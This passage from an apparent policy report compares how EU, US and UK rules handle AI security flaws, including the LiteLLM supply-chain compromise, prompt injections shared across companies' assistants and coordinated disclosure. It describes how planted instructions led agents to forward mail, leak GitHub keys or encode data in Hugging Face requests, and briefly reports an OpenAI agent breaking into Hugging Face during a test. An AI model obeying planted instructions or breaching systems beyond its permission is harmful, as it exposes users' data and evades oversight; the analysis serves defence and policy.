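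Authorities cannot order repairs under the CRA until December 2027. After that, they can order each manufacturer to replace the library in its products, but if volunteers maintain the library, it has no manufacturer of its own to receive an order. These limits may matter less than they seem to, because an order is likely to come too late to stop a fast attack and cannot cancel keys already stolen from a manufacturer's customers. In the earlier attack, in March, PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM packages within an hour, and an authority is unlikely to issue an order that quickly.

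### Event B: one attack text, several companies' models

If a researcher discovers a hidden instruction that makes assistants built on three companies' models forward private mail, and tests it only on their own accounts, the CRA does not require anyone to report the flaw, because no malicious actor has exploited it. The researcher or the companies may still report it voluntarily. EchoLeak and the thousands of successful attacks in the Gray Swan contests would not have triggered the reporting duty either.

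Suppose a criminal uses the text against customers of company X's assistant. If that assistant is a covered product, X must send an early warning to its CSIRT and ENISA within 24 hours of learning about the attack, and it must also warn affected users. Company Y, whose model is equally vulnerable, has no such duty until it learns that someone has exploited its own product. Company Z offers its assistant only through a website, so the CRA may not apply to it.

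The CRA does not oblige X to warn Y or Z. From December 2027, a product's maker will have to report flaws in a component to the component's supplier. X would therefore have to inform the developer of a model built into its product, but not a competitor with a different model. If X voluntarily reports that criminals are exploiting Y's product, Article 15(4) of the CRA will require the CSIRT to inform Y without undue delay. But X would first have to discover that the text works on Y's product, and it has no duty to check.

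The 72-hour notification has to describe only the general nature of the exploit. If the exploit is a malicious library, every other user can check whether they have it from its name and version number. If it is an attack text, a description such as "hidden instruction in an email" gives Y almost no new information, because success often depends on the exact wording. Y would need the text itself to test its model, but the text becomes more likely to leak as more people receive it.

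The AI Act adds a second route for the most capable models. If the attack on X leads to a serious incident, the model's provider must report it to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Office supervises all providers of such models, so it is well placed to notice when two of them report the same attack. If the Commission has the necessary concern about systemic risk, it could then evaluate the models and require each provider to reduce the risk. The Commission already has these powers, whereas repair orders under the CRA will not be available until December 2027.

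This route depends on authorities interpreting "serious incident" to include stolen mail and "systemic risk" to include a weakness found in both strong and weak models. If they reject either interpretation, the Commission's power to demand a repair becomes uncertain. Article 55 does not cover smaller models unless the Commission designates them.

### Whether several laws together close the gaps

A defender of EU law could reply that no single law was meant to cover both events. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires many important organisations and cloud providers to report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. If Z's website counts as a cloud service, NIS2 may cover what the CRA leaves out. Data protection law normally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach. Under DORA, a bank must report a major incident within four hours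 of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it.

This reply is largely right about reporting actual harm. A bank that loses customer data through a poisoned software library might have to inform its financial supervisor and its data protection authority, while the maker of the affected product informs a CSIRT and ENISA. The CRA requires authorities under the AI Act to pass on findings relevant to the CRA, and ENISA can send reports to the EU's network for managing large cyber crises.

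The reply is also partly right about warning other companies. Under NIS2, the CSIRTs that coordinate disclosure are responsible for contacting the organisations concerned and managing vulnerabilities that affect several of them. NIS2's definition of a vulnerability includes flaws in services, so an assistant available only through a website is not automatically excluded. In Event A, a competent CSIRT could warn other companies quickly by publishing the package's name and version.

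For Event B, the CSIRT would first have to find out which other models the text works on. None of the provisions described here requires X to test its competitors' models, or Y to test its own against an attack it hasn't heard of. The CSIRT can ask for help, but it has no deadline for finding everyone affected. Even with reporting rules, therefore, an authority may know about the attack and have the task of contacting those affected, while nobody has a clear duty to identify them.

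Even together, the laws give the volunteer maintainer no duty to report, probably for good reason. A volunteer who faced fines or a 24-hour deadline might stop maintaining the library. The companies that profit from it are better able to bear the burden, and the CRA's rules on checking components and reporting flaws will place more of it on them from December 2027.

EU legislators expected the laws to interact. A recital of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) says the Commission should evaluate the combined effects of the EU's cybersecurity rules in its periodic reviews. By 11 September 2028, the Commission must report on how well the CRA's reporting platform works, but its first full review of the CRA is not due until 11 December 2030.

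## American and British frameworks for AI security

The United States and Britain leave most decisions about AI security to the organisations that build and use AI systems. Both governments publish detailed guidance, but a company that ignores it usually breaks no law. Since the summer of 2026, American politicians have worked on stricter measures for the most capable models, mostly concerning dangerous capabilities such as the ability to break into computers. Security flaws are a different problem, because they let an attacker use a product against its own users, and they can be serious even in fairly weak models.

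### What NIST recommends

NIST writes technical guidance and has no power to regulate companies. Version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides the work into four functions. An organisation should assign responsibility for AI risks (govern), identify the risks a system poses where people use it (map), test for them (measure) and act on the results (manage). Security is one of several goals, including fairness and privacy. The framework also recommends setting policies for third-party software and data, planning for failures in high-risk third-party systems, and telling affected people about incidents.

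The NIST framework describes outcomes but doesn't prescribe methods, so two firms could both follow it and protect their email assistants quite differently. A companion document from July 2024 covers generative AI, including prompt injection. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an unofficial guide, reports that NIST has announced no timetable for a new version.

The NIST page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists the agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as final since 24 March 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, gives each type an identifier and describes known defences, but it does not require organisations to do anything. Two firms can use the identifiers to establish that they suffered the same type of attack, but not whether the same attack text would work on both.

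The other two documents are unfinished. The Cyber AI Profile adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies already use, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) was published as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and was open for comment until the end of January. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first of these areas is about flaws in AI products. NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The change from "AI" to "SI" in the name follows an executive order of 29 September directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

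The control overlays are the most practical of the four. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and other organisations may use. An overlay selects and adapts the controls that matter for a particular purpose. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page lists planned overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

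Only the overlay for predictive AI has an outline, in which NIST (2026) proposes about 60 controls. NIST adapts each existing control to AI, states when in the system's life it applies and links it to an attack in the taxonomy. Under "least privilege", for instance, an organisation gives users, services, models and pipelines only the access they need. If LiteLLM had done this, the token on its agent platform could not have given control of all its code. Other controls cover stopping data from leaving the network and checking that components are authentic. One of the two worked cases is software that screens job applicants' CVs.

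The outline is written for organisations that already have a cybersecurity programme and NIST's standard controls for moderate-risk systems. A bank may have both, but a dental practice almost certainly doesn't. NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026, but on 20 October its project page still had only a concept paper and the outline. It plans to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". Firms that run AI agents, which have the most access that could be misused, will probably wait longest because the agent volume is last in the planned order.

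### CAISI's tests of AI agents

In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested whether planted instructions could hijack an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. New attacks that the institute developed with its British counterpart raised this to 81%. In a separate comparison, repeating each attack up to 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

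An organisation that had relied on the older attacks would have thought its agent fairly safe. The institute therefore recommended updating such tests continually. It also recommended reporting results for each harmful task, because an average can hide the difference between sending a harmless email and running an attacker's program. Later results from Gray Swan's automated attacker also depended on how strong the test was.

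In January 2026 CAISI asked the public for evidence on how to secure agents, and in February it announced an initiative to develop standards for them. Its work on the second Gray Swan contest let it compare attacks across several companies' models. Most developers can make such comparisons only on models they can pay to use, and a competitor might object. A government centre can make them with the companies' cooperation, although CAISI cannot order anyone to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

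### The British Code and the ETSI standard

Britain's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, covers security but not dangerous capabilities. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal and divide the work among the developers who build a model or system, the system operators who deploy it, and the data custodians who control the data it uses.

Several provisions address the faults in the LiteLLM and EchoLeak cases. Under these provisions, organisations should keep track of their models, data and software, and give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. They should test the system before release and monitor it afterwards. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model or component should be able to justify the choice in writing. Developers and operators should publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities.

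The Code uses "shall" for many of these points, but the word binds only organisations that want to claim they follow the Code. ETSI, a standards body based in France, turned the Code into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223, at the end of that year. A buyer can now require a supplier by contract to meet the standard. Meeting it does not by itself establish compliance with the EU's AI Act, for which the European Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards.

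Under the Code, developers tell operators about security updates, and operators tell users about changes that affect them. Another developer whose model has the same weakness is outside this supply chain, so the Code does not entitle it to a warning.

### The White House accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to four layers of checks:

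1. Internal controls on models during training and use.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

On 3 December the companies accepted dates for these promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each will form its team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

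It is also unclear what the auditors will measure. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. If each company writes its own minimum standards, all six could receive favourable audits while providing different levels of protection. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which could solve this, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

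Most of the accord treats the model as a possible attacker. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An assistant that forwards private mail because of a hidden sentence in an invoice is using the mailbox in an unintended way, so an auditor could reasonably treat prompt injection as covered. But an auditor who read the accord as a document about dangerous capabilities could leave it out.

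Microsoft did not sign, so the accord does not cover Copilot, where researchers found EchoLeak. It also does not cover the makers of libraries such as LiteLLM. Crowell & Moring note that the text refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models, a much larger group than the six signatories, but that group is not required to take part.

### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on AI security, but some states had gone further. Tam explains in *United States* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, and annual audits in Illinois begin in 2028.

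The federal bills gained urgency in July, when OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Under the version introduced in July, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive incident reports and license independent organisations to assess developers (Lori Trahan's office, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, puts the reporting deadline at 72 hours and notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm. That makes the bill more useful for early warning than a law that requires reports only after someone has been harmed. But the bill targets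 catastrophic risk, and according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the government could restrict a company's development only if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A flaw that leaks a thousand firms' email would probably not qualify. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that companies that only use other companies' AI tools would have the lightest duties.

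Trahan, one of the sponsors, published an outline of a revised version on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the revised version would keep state laws that protect people better, whereas the July version would have displaced some of them.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability could cover security flaws if a court counted a hijacked assistant's theft of somebody's mail as such an action, though the developer would presumably reply that the attacker caused the theft. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest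 of the three but note that most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or shut down. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Such an order would work against a model that is out of control, but it is a poor way to deal with a flaw in an office assistant. If thousands of firms depend on a model, switching it off harms them all at once, as the CrowdStrike outage did. The order would make sense only if continued use was more dangerous than the interruption. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

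Two other proposals deal more directly with the security of deployed products. According to a summary from Lori Trahan's office, a June discussion draft would have directed CAISI to write voluntary guidance on resistance to attack, supply-chain threats and tampering with models, and would have given the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced in September, would direct NIST to write guidelines for organisations on tracking their agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. WLRN reports that the sponsors had not yet formally introduced it. Both proposals would add to the voluntary guidance without requiring any firm to follow it.

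Anthropic, an AI company, has proposed a much higher threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. EchoLeak would have been far below it, as would any theft that cost many firms small amounts that were hard to add up.

### How the measures compare

| | Force | Who is covered | Unit | Duty to warn others | Power to order a repair |
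|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Any organisation | One organisation | Recommends telling affected people | None |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile and overlays | Voluntary drafts | Any organisation with a security programme | One organisation | None | None |
| British Code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Developers, operators, data custodians | One organisation and its supply chain | Developers should tell operators about updates | None |
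| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Each company, with joint meetings | None | None outside the company |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Binding if passed | Mainly large frontier developers | One developer | Report to the Commerce Department | Restrict development if catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Binding if passed | The largest commercial systems | One operator | Report to Homeland Security within 15 days | Slowdown or shutdown |

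None of the six frameworks applies to a group of similar deployments as a unit. An organisation can follow all the voluntary guidance without finding out that a thousand others use the same library. The reports to the Commerce Department would at least bring together information from several developers, as reports to the AI Office do in the EU.

### A compromised library and a shared attack text

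These frameworks would help in the first of the two events used to test EU law, in which attackers poison a library that thousands of AI deployments use. A firm that follows the British Code or NIST's controls would know that it runs the library, check that new versions are authentic and keep valuable keys away from it. Widespread use of these measures would therefore protect many firms from the same attack.

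The frameworks do less to ensure that users are warned of an attack. NIST's standard controls include agreements for suppliers to notify customers of a compromise, so a firm that had adopted the controls might hear from a company that sells it an AI product. Most users of a free library have no contract with its maintainer and would have to learn of the attack from the news. The accord would not help, because no signatory maintains the library. The FRONTIER and AI Kill Switch Acts would not cover the maintainer, which would be far too small.

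Other laws fill some of this gap. Every American state requires companies to notify people whose personal data is stolen, and British data protection law, like the EU's, normally requires organisations to report such breaches to the regulator. These duties begin after the theft and are meant to protect the people whose data was stolen, so other firms that still have the poisoned version installed may not be warned.

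In the second event, a criminal finds an attack text that works on assistants from companies X, Y and Z, and X notices the attack first. NIST's outline includes a control called "Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information", under which a developer uses what others have learned from similar systems. Y should therefore learn from X's incident, but the control does not require X to tell Y, so Y can learn only what X chooses to publish.

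If all three companies had signed the accord, X could raise the attack at one of their regular meetings. The accord describes these meetings as covering standards and best practices, so they are better suited to general lessons than to urgent warnings. The companies' lawyers might also hesitate to exchange confidential details with competitors because of antitrust concerns.

A researcher who found the text could report it through the disclosure policies that the British Code recommends, but would have to contact each company separately. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the researcher could report it once, through a confidential system that would accept submissions from any "member of the public", according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. An official could then ask CAISI to test the text on the other models.

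The SAFE AI Act might do more, because evaluators from one government body would work inside several companies. If they found text that hijacked one company's model, they could test it on the others' models before those companies released their next versions. But the draft focuses mainly on dangerous models, so the evaluators might have little time for an attack that steals email. They would also need to keep a collection of working attacks, and attackers would have reason to steal it.

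In either event, no general order would require anyone to repair the flaw. The American cybersecurity agency CISA can direct federal civilian agencies to fix their own systems, but this power does not extend to private firms. The bills provide for stopping a model, but customers facing an attack text usually need a narrower remedy, such as removing the assistant's permission to forward mail until the provider blocks the attack.

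### How many companies have adopted the guidance

Voluntary guidance protects only the organisations that follow it, and nobody has published a good count of how many do. The best recent evidence is indirect. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies said publicly about AI risks. The sample included the 100 largest by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked each for 24 types of risk. A language model sorted the passages, and people reviewed every classification.

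Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 (plus or minus about eight percentage points). Although 96 of the top 100 deployed AI in their work or products, only 15 acknowledged vulnerabilities in AI systems or in the tools for building them, a category that includes prompt injection and the LiteLLM compromises. By comparison, 35 mentioned weapons and cyberattacks that use AI. Companies, like Congress, seem to pay more attention to AI as a weapon than to flaws in the AI they deploy.

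Saeri and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged security vulnerabilities. This figure is less reliable than it looks because much of it depends on one company. Each of the 100 largest companies counts once in the estimate and each of the others sampled counts nine times, so the 24 companies in 1,000 must be the 15 from the top group plus a single company from the random sample. The published range of 1.5% to 6.4% is a better guide, and even its upper end is low.

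A company whose public documents don't mention AI security may still protect its agents carefully and stay silent to avoid helping attackers. That reason justifies silence about security better than silence about discrimination. A company may also publish a paragraph on AI risk without changing anything it does. Among the 100 largest companies, 71 reported taking some measure against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail to show which risk it addressed. Most of the documents were collected in January and February 2026, before TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM. The study could not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when Saeri and colleagues chose the sample.

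The volume of advice may be part of the problem. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, describe an earlier project at their research centre that found 7,741 recommendations in 52 guidance documents and condensed them to 258. The originals often overlapped, sometimes conflicted and frequently set goals without explaining how to reach them. A company with a security department can work through 258 recommendations, but a small firm is more likely to depend on the settings its supplier chose.

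Pressure from regulators and prosecutors could raise adoption without a new law. KPMG (2026) expects that regulators may use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care. On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance for prosecutors who assess compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials emphasised controls on agents, monitoring and independent testing. The guidance gives firms a reason to keep evidence of their precautions, but prosecutors normally review a compliance programme after something has gone wrong.

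### Whether voluntary standards keep up better than law

Defenders of voluntary standards argue that attacks on AI change too fast for legislation. A standards body can revise a document in months, while a legislature may need years and then leave an outdated rule in force. There is good evidence that legislation is slow. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed in June that the United States still had not settled which incidents count.

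Some of this voluntary work has moved quickly. NIST published a revised taxonomy 14 months after the previous edition, Britain's Code became a European Standard within a year, and the White House accord gained dates about two months after its signing. But the AI Risk Management Framework has stayed in its first version for almost four years, and NIST has worked on the Profile and the overlays for more than a year without finishing either. In the same period, researchers demonstrated EchoLeak and criminals compromised LiteLLM twice. A voluntary process can be fast when a government wants a result and the participants agree, but nothing requires it to be fast.

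Frequent revision also burdens users. Crichton and colleagues describe detailed advice as a "moving target" for those who write it and those who carry it out. They add that AI models are still software, and that many security practices developed over decades continue to apply. LiteLLM's failure to cancel an exposed key supports this second point.

Britain has used voluntary standards as a step towards law before. Its 2018 code for the security of connected consumer devices, such as cameras and speakers, became an ETSI standard in 2020. In April 2024 three of its requirements became compulsory: no universal default passwords, a way to report vulnerabilities, and a statement of how long the product will receive security updates. This gave manufacturers years to prepare and let the government choose requirements that had proved workable, but customers waited more than five years for these protections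 to be required by law.

There is some evidence that requiring companies to disclose information changes their behaviour, even if nothing else is required. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British listed companies, which cut their carbon emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after they had to report them. Security is harder to measure than emissions, so a similar rule for AI might produce longer reports with little improvement in security.

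The need for speed is a much better argument for keeping technical methods out of law than for keeping duties voluntary. A statute that prescribed a particular filter against prompt injection would soon be out of date, but a duty to tell other affected companies about an attack would not need rewriting each time somebody released a new model.

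## Reporting a flaw that many AI products share

A duty to warn other companies about an attack is of little use without a way to reach them. Software security has an established method called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a vulnerability tells those who can fix it before telling the public. This works best when the flaw is in one company's product and that company can repair it. It works less well for a prompt injection that affects several companies' assistants and that none of them can fix completely.

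### From private report to public record

Disclosure usually takes four steps.

1. The finder sends the supplier a private report that explains how to reproduce the flaw.
2. The two sides agree on an embargo, a period in which neither will publish anything.
3. The supplier develops a repair or, failing that, a measure that limits the damage.
4. On an agreed date, the supplier publishes an advisory with a CVE, a public identifier for that one vulnerability.

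Security tools can compare the list of CVEs with a firm's installed software and flag versions that need an update. The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort, runs the list and authorises organisations called numbering authorities, many of them suppliers, to issue CVE identifiers.

These steps are common practice, but the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) do not require them. The rules do limit a supplier's ability to block an identifier by refusing to cooperate. A supplier that is a numbering authority normally has the first right to issue an identifier for its own product. But if the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or stays silent for 72 hours, a higher authority in the program must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have someone else issue the identifier.

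### An ordinary bug in an AI coding agent

A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went through this process in June 2026. The agent can fetch web pages but normally needs permission to contact a site. According to *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, all of huggingface.co was approved in advance, although anyone can publish files there. An attacker who planted instructions in something the agent read could make it request the attacker's own files. Hugging Face counts such requests as downloads, so the attacker could extract private data by encoding it in the pattern of requests.

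The security company Novee reported the bug through HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies. The official record, the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), shows that GitHub, which assigned the bug's identifier, reserved it on 12 June and published it on 23 June. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* dates the first publication to 13 June and the repair to 17 June, so either the embargo ended early or one of the dates is wrong.

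Version 2.1.163 contains the fix, so users can check whether they have it. Testers can verify it by asking the agent to fetch a page from Hugging Face and seeing whether it requests permission. Planted instructions may still influence the agent because the fix, much like Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak, closed only one route for getting data out.

Even in this simple case, the severity ratings conflicted. The usual measure, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10. The bug scores 9.1 (critical) under version 3 and 6.0 (medium) under version 4, so how soon a firm that repairs critical flaws first would fix it depended on which version the firm used. The repair also didn't reach some people who got Claude Code from another supplier. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists an older version of the agent inside one of the company's products for programmers, with the status "Fix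 deferred". The shared identifier at least let Red Hat's customers find out that they had the flaw.

### One attack pattern in three companies' agents

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, worked with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University on a flaw shared by products from different companies. They attacked three agents that work on GitHub. The agents read text that strangers can write, such as the title of a proposed code change, and they also hold secret keys and can run commands. Instructions planted in such text made all three reveal keys. Guan worded and hid the instructions differently for each agent, but the pattern of attack was the same.

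SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how the companies responded.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
| Reward paid | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Response | Blocked one command | Added warnings to the model's instructions | Called it a known architectural limitation |

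Anthropic received the report in October 2025, raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid the reward in November. GitHub first replied that it knew of the issue and "could not reproduce" it, then paid in March 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the companies published an advisory or a CVE, although Anthropic added to the security advice in its documentation.

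Staying on one version had protected many LiteLLM users from malware, but here anyone who stayed on an old version kept the flaw. Their security scanners had no CVE to look for.

### Who must repair the flaw, and how anyone can tell

Each company could change its own agent. But GitHub also ran the platform that hosted the planted text, and customers decided which keys an agent could access. GitHub may be right to call the flaw an "architectural limitation", but that doesn't settle who should remove it.

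The CVE rules partly address how to report a flaw that many products share. Products that share the vulnerable code get a single identifier, while products with similar flaws in separate code get one each. When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functions, each gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use those functions. Otherwise, one identifier covers them all.

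The main dispute about prompt injection is whether agents can be built securely despite it. Nobody can make a model ignore every planted instruction, but an agent without access to keys cannot leak them. Guan blamed the combination of untrusted text, powerful tools and secrets in one place, which each agent's designers could have avoided. On that reading, each of the three agents had a separate vulnerability that someone was responsible for fixing.

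The flaw is harder to confirm because a model may respond differently to the same text each time. The Next Web doesn't explain why GitHub could not reproduce Guan's attack, but chance alone can produce that result. An attack that works one time in five will fail five times in a row in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a company that closes the report after trying it only five times will often dismiss a real flaw.

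The same problem makes it hard to confirm a repair. To be 95% confident that an attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts without a success (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). A 1% success rate would still compromise about ten of a thousand deployments that received the text. The 300 attempts also test only one wording of the attack. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle but would need new wording. Guan had not attempted a full bypass, so nobody has shown whether the repair worked.

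Under the CVE rules, getting past a defence that everyone knows is imperfect should not normally count as a vulnerability. This makes sense for antivirus software, which always misses some malware. But under the same rule, an AI company can respond to a report by improving its filter, and perhaps never have to publish anything when someone rewords the attack to get past it. If a repair is incomplete, a numbering authority may treat the remaining flaw as a new vulnerability, but it doesn't have to.

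Severity scores add to the confusion. Anthropic rated Guan's attack 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100 for it. The basic CVSS score has no field for the share of attempts that succeed or the number of firms that run the product, the two numbers that matter most for systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* criticizes developers for grading jailbreak reports about their own models by opaque standards, and proposes that they publish the standards.

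Publication is the most difficult step. When Anthropic's bug became public, attackers learned about it, but users had an update to install. A published attack text may keep working until a complete repair exists. Silence also does harm, as the users of old versions show. One compromise is to name the affected products and the permissions that customers should remove, but withhold the exact wording, as Håkon Måløy did with his Copilot for Word attack. The CVE rules allow this, because an identifier requires a description of the flaw, not a working attack. Authorities should issue the identifier whether or not a repair exists.

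### Records of harm and records of causes

AI incident schemes and security disclosure both collect reports about AI failures, but neither suits an attack like Guan's very well. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, argues that incident schemes record harm while security disclosure records causes, and concludes that adapting either one to AI security is "doomed to fail".

The OECD's standard format for reporting AI incidents has 29 fields, covering matters such as who suffered harm and what kind. None covers the attacker or the weakness the attacker used. If a bank's AI assistant leaked customer records, a regulator could learn from such a report how serious the leak was, but another bank's supplier could not learn what to repair. The format also provides no way to limit a report to the companies that need to build a defence, so sharing it may inform attackers as well.

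Security databases are poorly suited to AI flaws because they assume a definite fault in software that outsiders can inspect. Bieringer and colleagues give several reasons why AI differs.

- Nearly all models are open to the known types of attack, so another entry stating that a model is vulnerable adds little. It would be more useful to record which weaknesses attackers exploit in practice.
- Companies keep their models and data secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify a report.
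- The cause may lie in the training data, in a reused model or in the surrounding code, and sometimes nobody can prove which. Each team can then assume that another is responsible.
- The same error has different consequences in different products. A vision system that confuses red and green is dangerous in a car but merely annoying at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples.

They propose an independent organisation that would receive reports in confidence. A company that didn't want to reveal its model could demonstrate the flaw on a public one, and the organisation would check that the demonstration accurately reproduced the flaw. Companies would also pool harmful inputs in "disclosure datasets" and release them in batches, which would spread the work of preparing defences and give developers time to adapt.

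In the Gray Swan contest, attacks transferred mostly from robust models to weaker ones. This suggests that a public model used as a substitute in demonstrations could probably reproduce many of a stronger model's flaws, but a flaw found in the public model might not exist in the stronger one. Releasing reports in batches suits the slow work of training better models, but a firm under attack cannot wait for next quarter's release.

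### One report for every affected developer

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors, whose affiliations include Google, Microsoft and HackerOne. They start by observing that many researchers either don't report the flaws they find or tell only one developer when several have the same problem.

The proposal begins with a standard report in which the researcher names the system, gives the time of the test, explains how to reproduce the flaw and states which of the developer's policies the behaviour violates. For a flaw in a model's output, the researcher would also state how often the bad output appears. That would help developers reproduce the flaw, since a developer who knew that an attack worked one time in five would not give up after five failed attempts.

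The proposal also includes legal protection for researchers. A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a broad reading of those terms could cover security tests. Developers would publish rules for testing and promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken them. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who wanted to test the same text on products from three different companies would need a promise from each.

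The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to everyone who might have to act, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the embargo and handle requests to extend it. These decisions would be hard because waiting for the slowest company would keep everyone else's customers uninformed, while publishing sooner would leave that company's customers exposed to attack.

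In July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced FLARE-AI, a prototype of the reporting system, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They had compared 12 existing systems and found that they required different information and didn't pass reports to one another. A researcher who wanted to inform a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in forms. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones, and prepares one report for all the recipients. At launch, it could deliver reports directly to only a few organisations that had agreed to take part.

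FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on what the reporter writes, so someone still has to find out which other models an attack works on. The EU's reporting rules did not clearly require anyone to do this either.

MITRE, the American nonprofit that acts as secretariat of the CVE Program, has set up a scheme for sharing information about AI incidents. Bieringer and colleagues describe it as the only initiative focused on AI security. But they point out that MITRE's US government funding for the CVE Program nearly ran out in 2025, and they prefer a body that does not depend on one government.

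### Changes in the CVE Program

Under CVE Program rules in force since 25 August 2026, a numbering authority may not grant or refuse an identifier solely because a flaw concerns AI. If an authority cannot decide after a serious effort, it should issue one. The program's AI working group has drafted a guide for companies on when prompt injection and other AI flaws should receive an identifier. According to CVE Board minutes, the group stressed that most problems arise in applications built on models rather than in the models themselves.

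AI companies may also take a larger part in the CVE program. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* quotes a speaker who named Anthropic as a potential numbering authority because it finds vulnerabilities in other people's software. That work is different from reporting flaws in Anthropic's own models.

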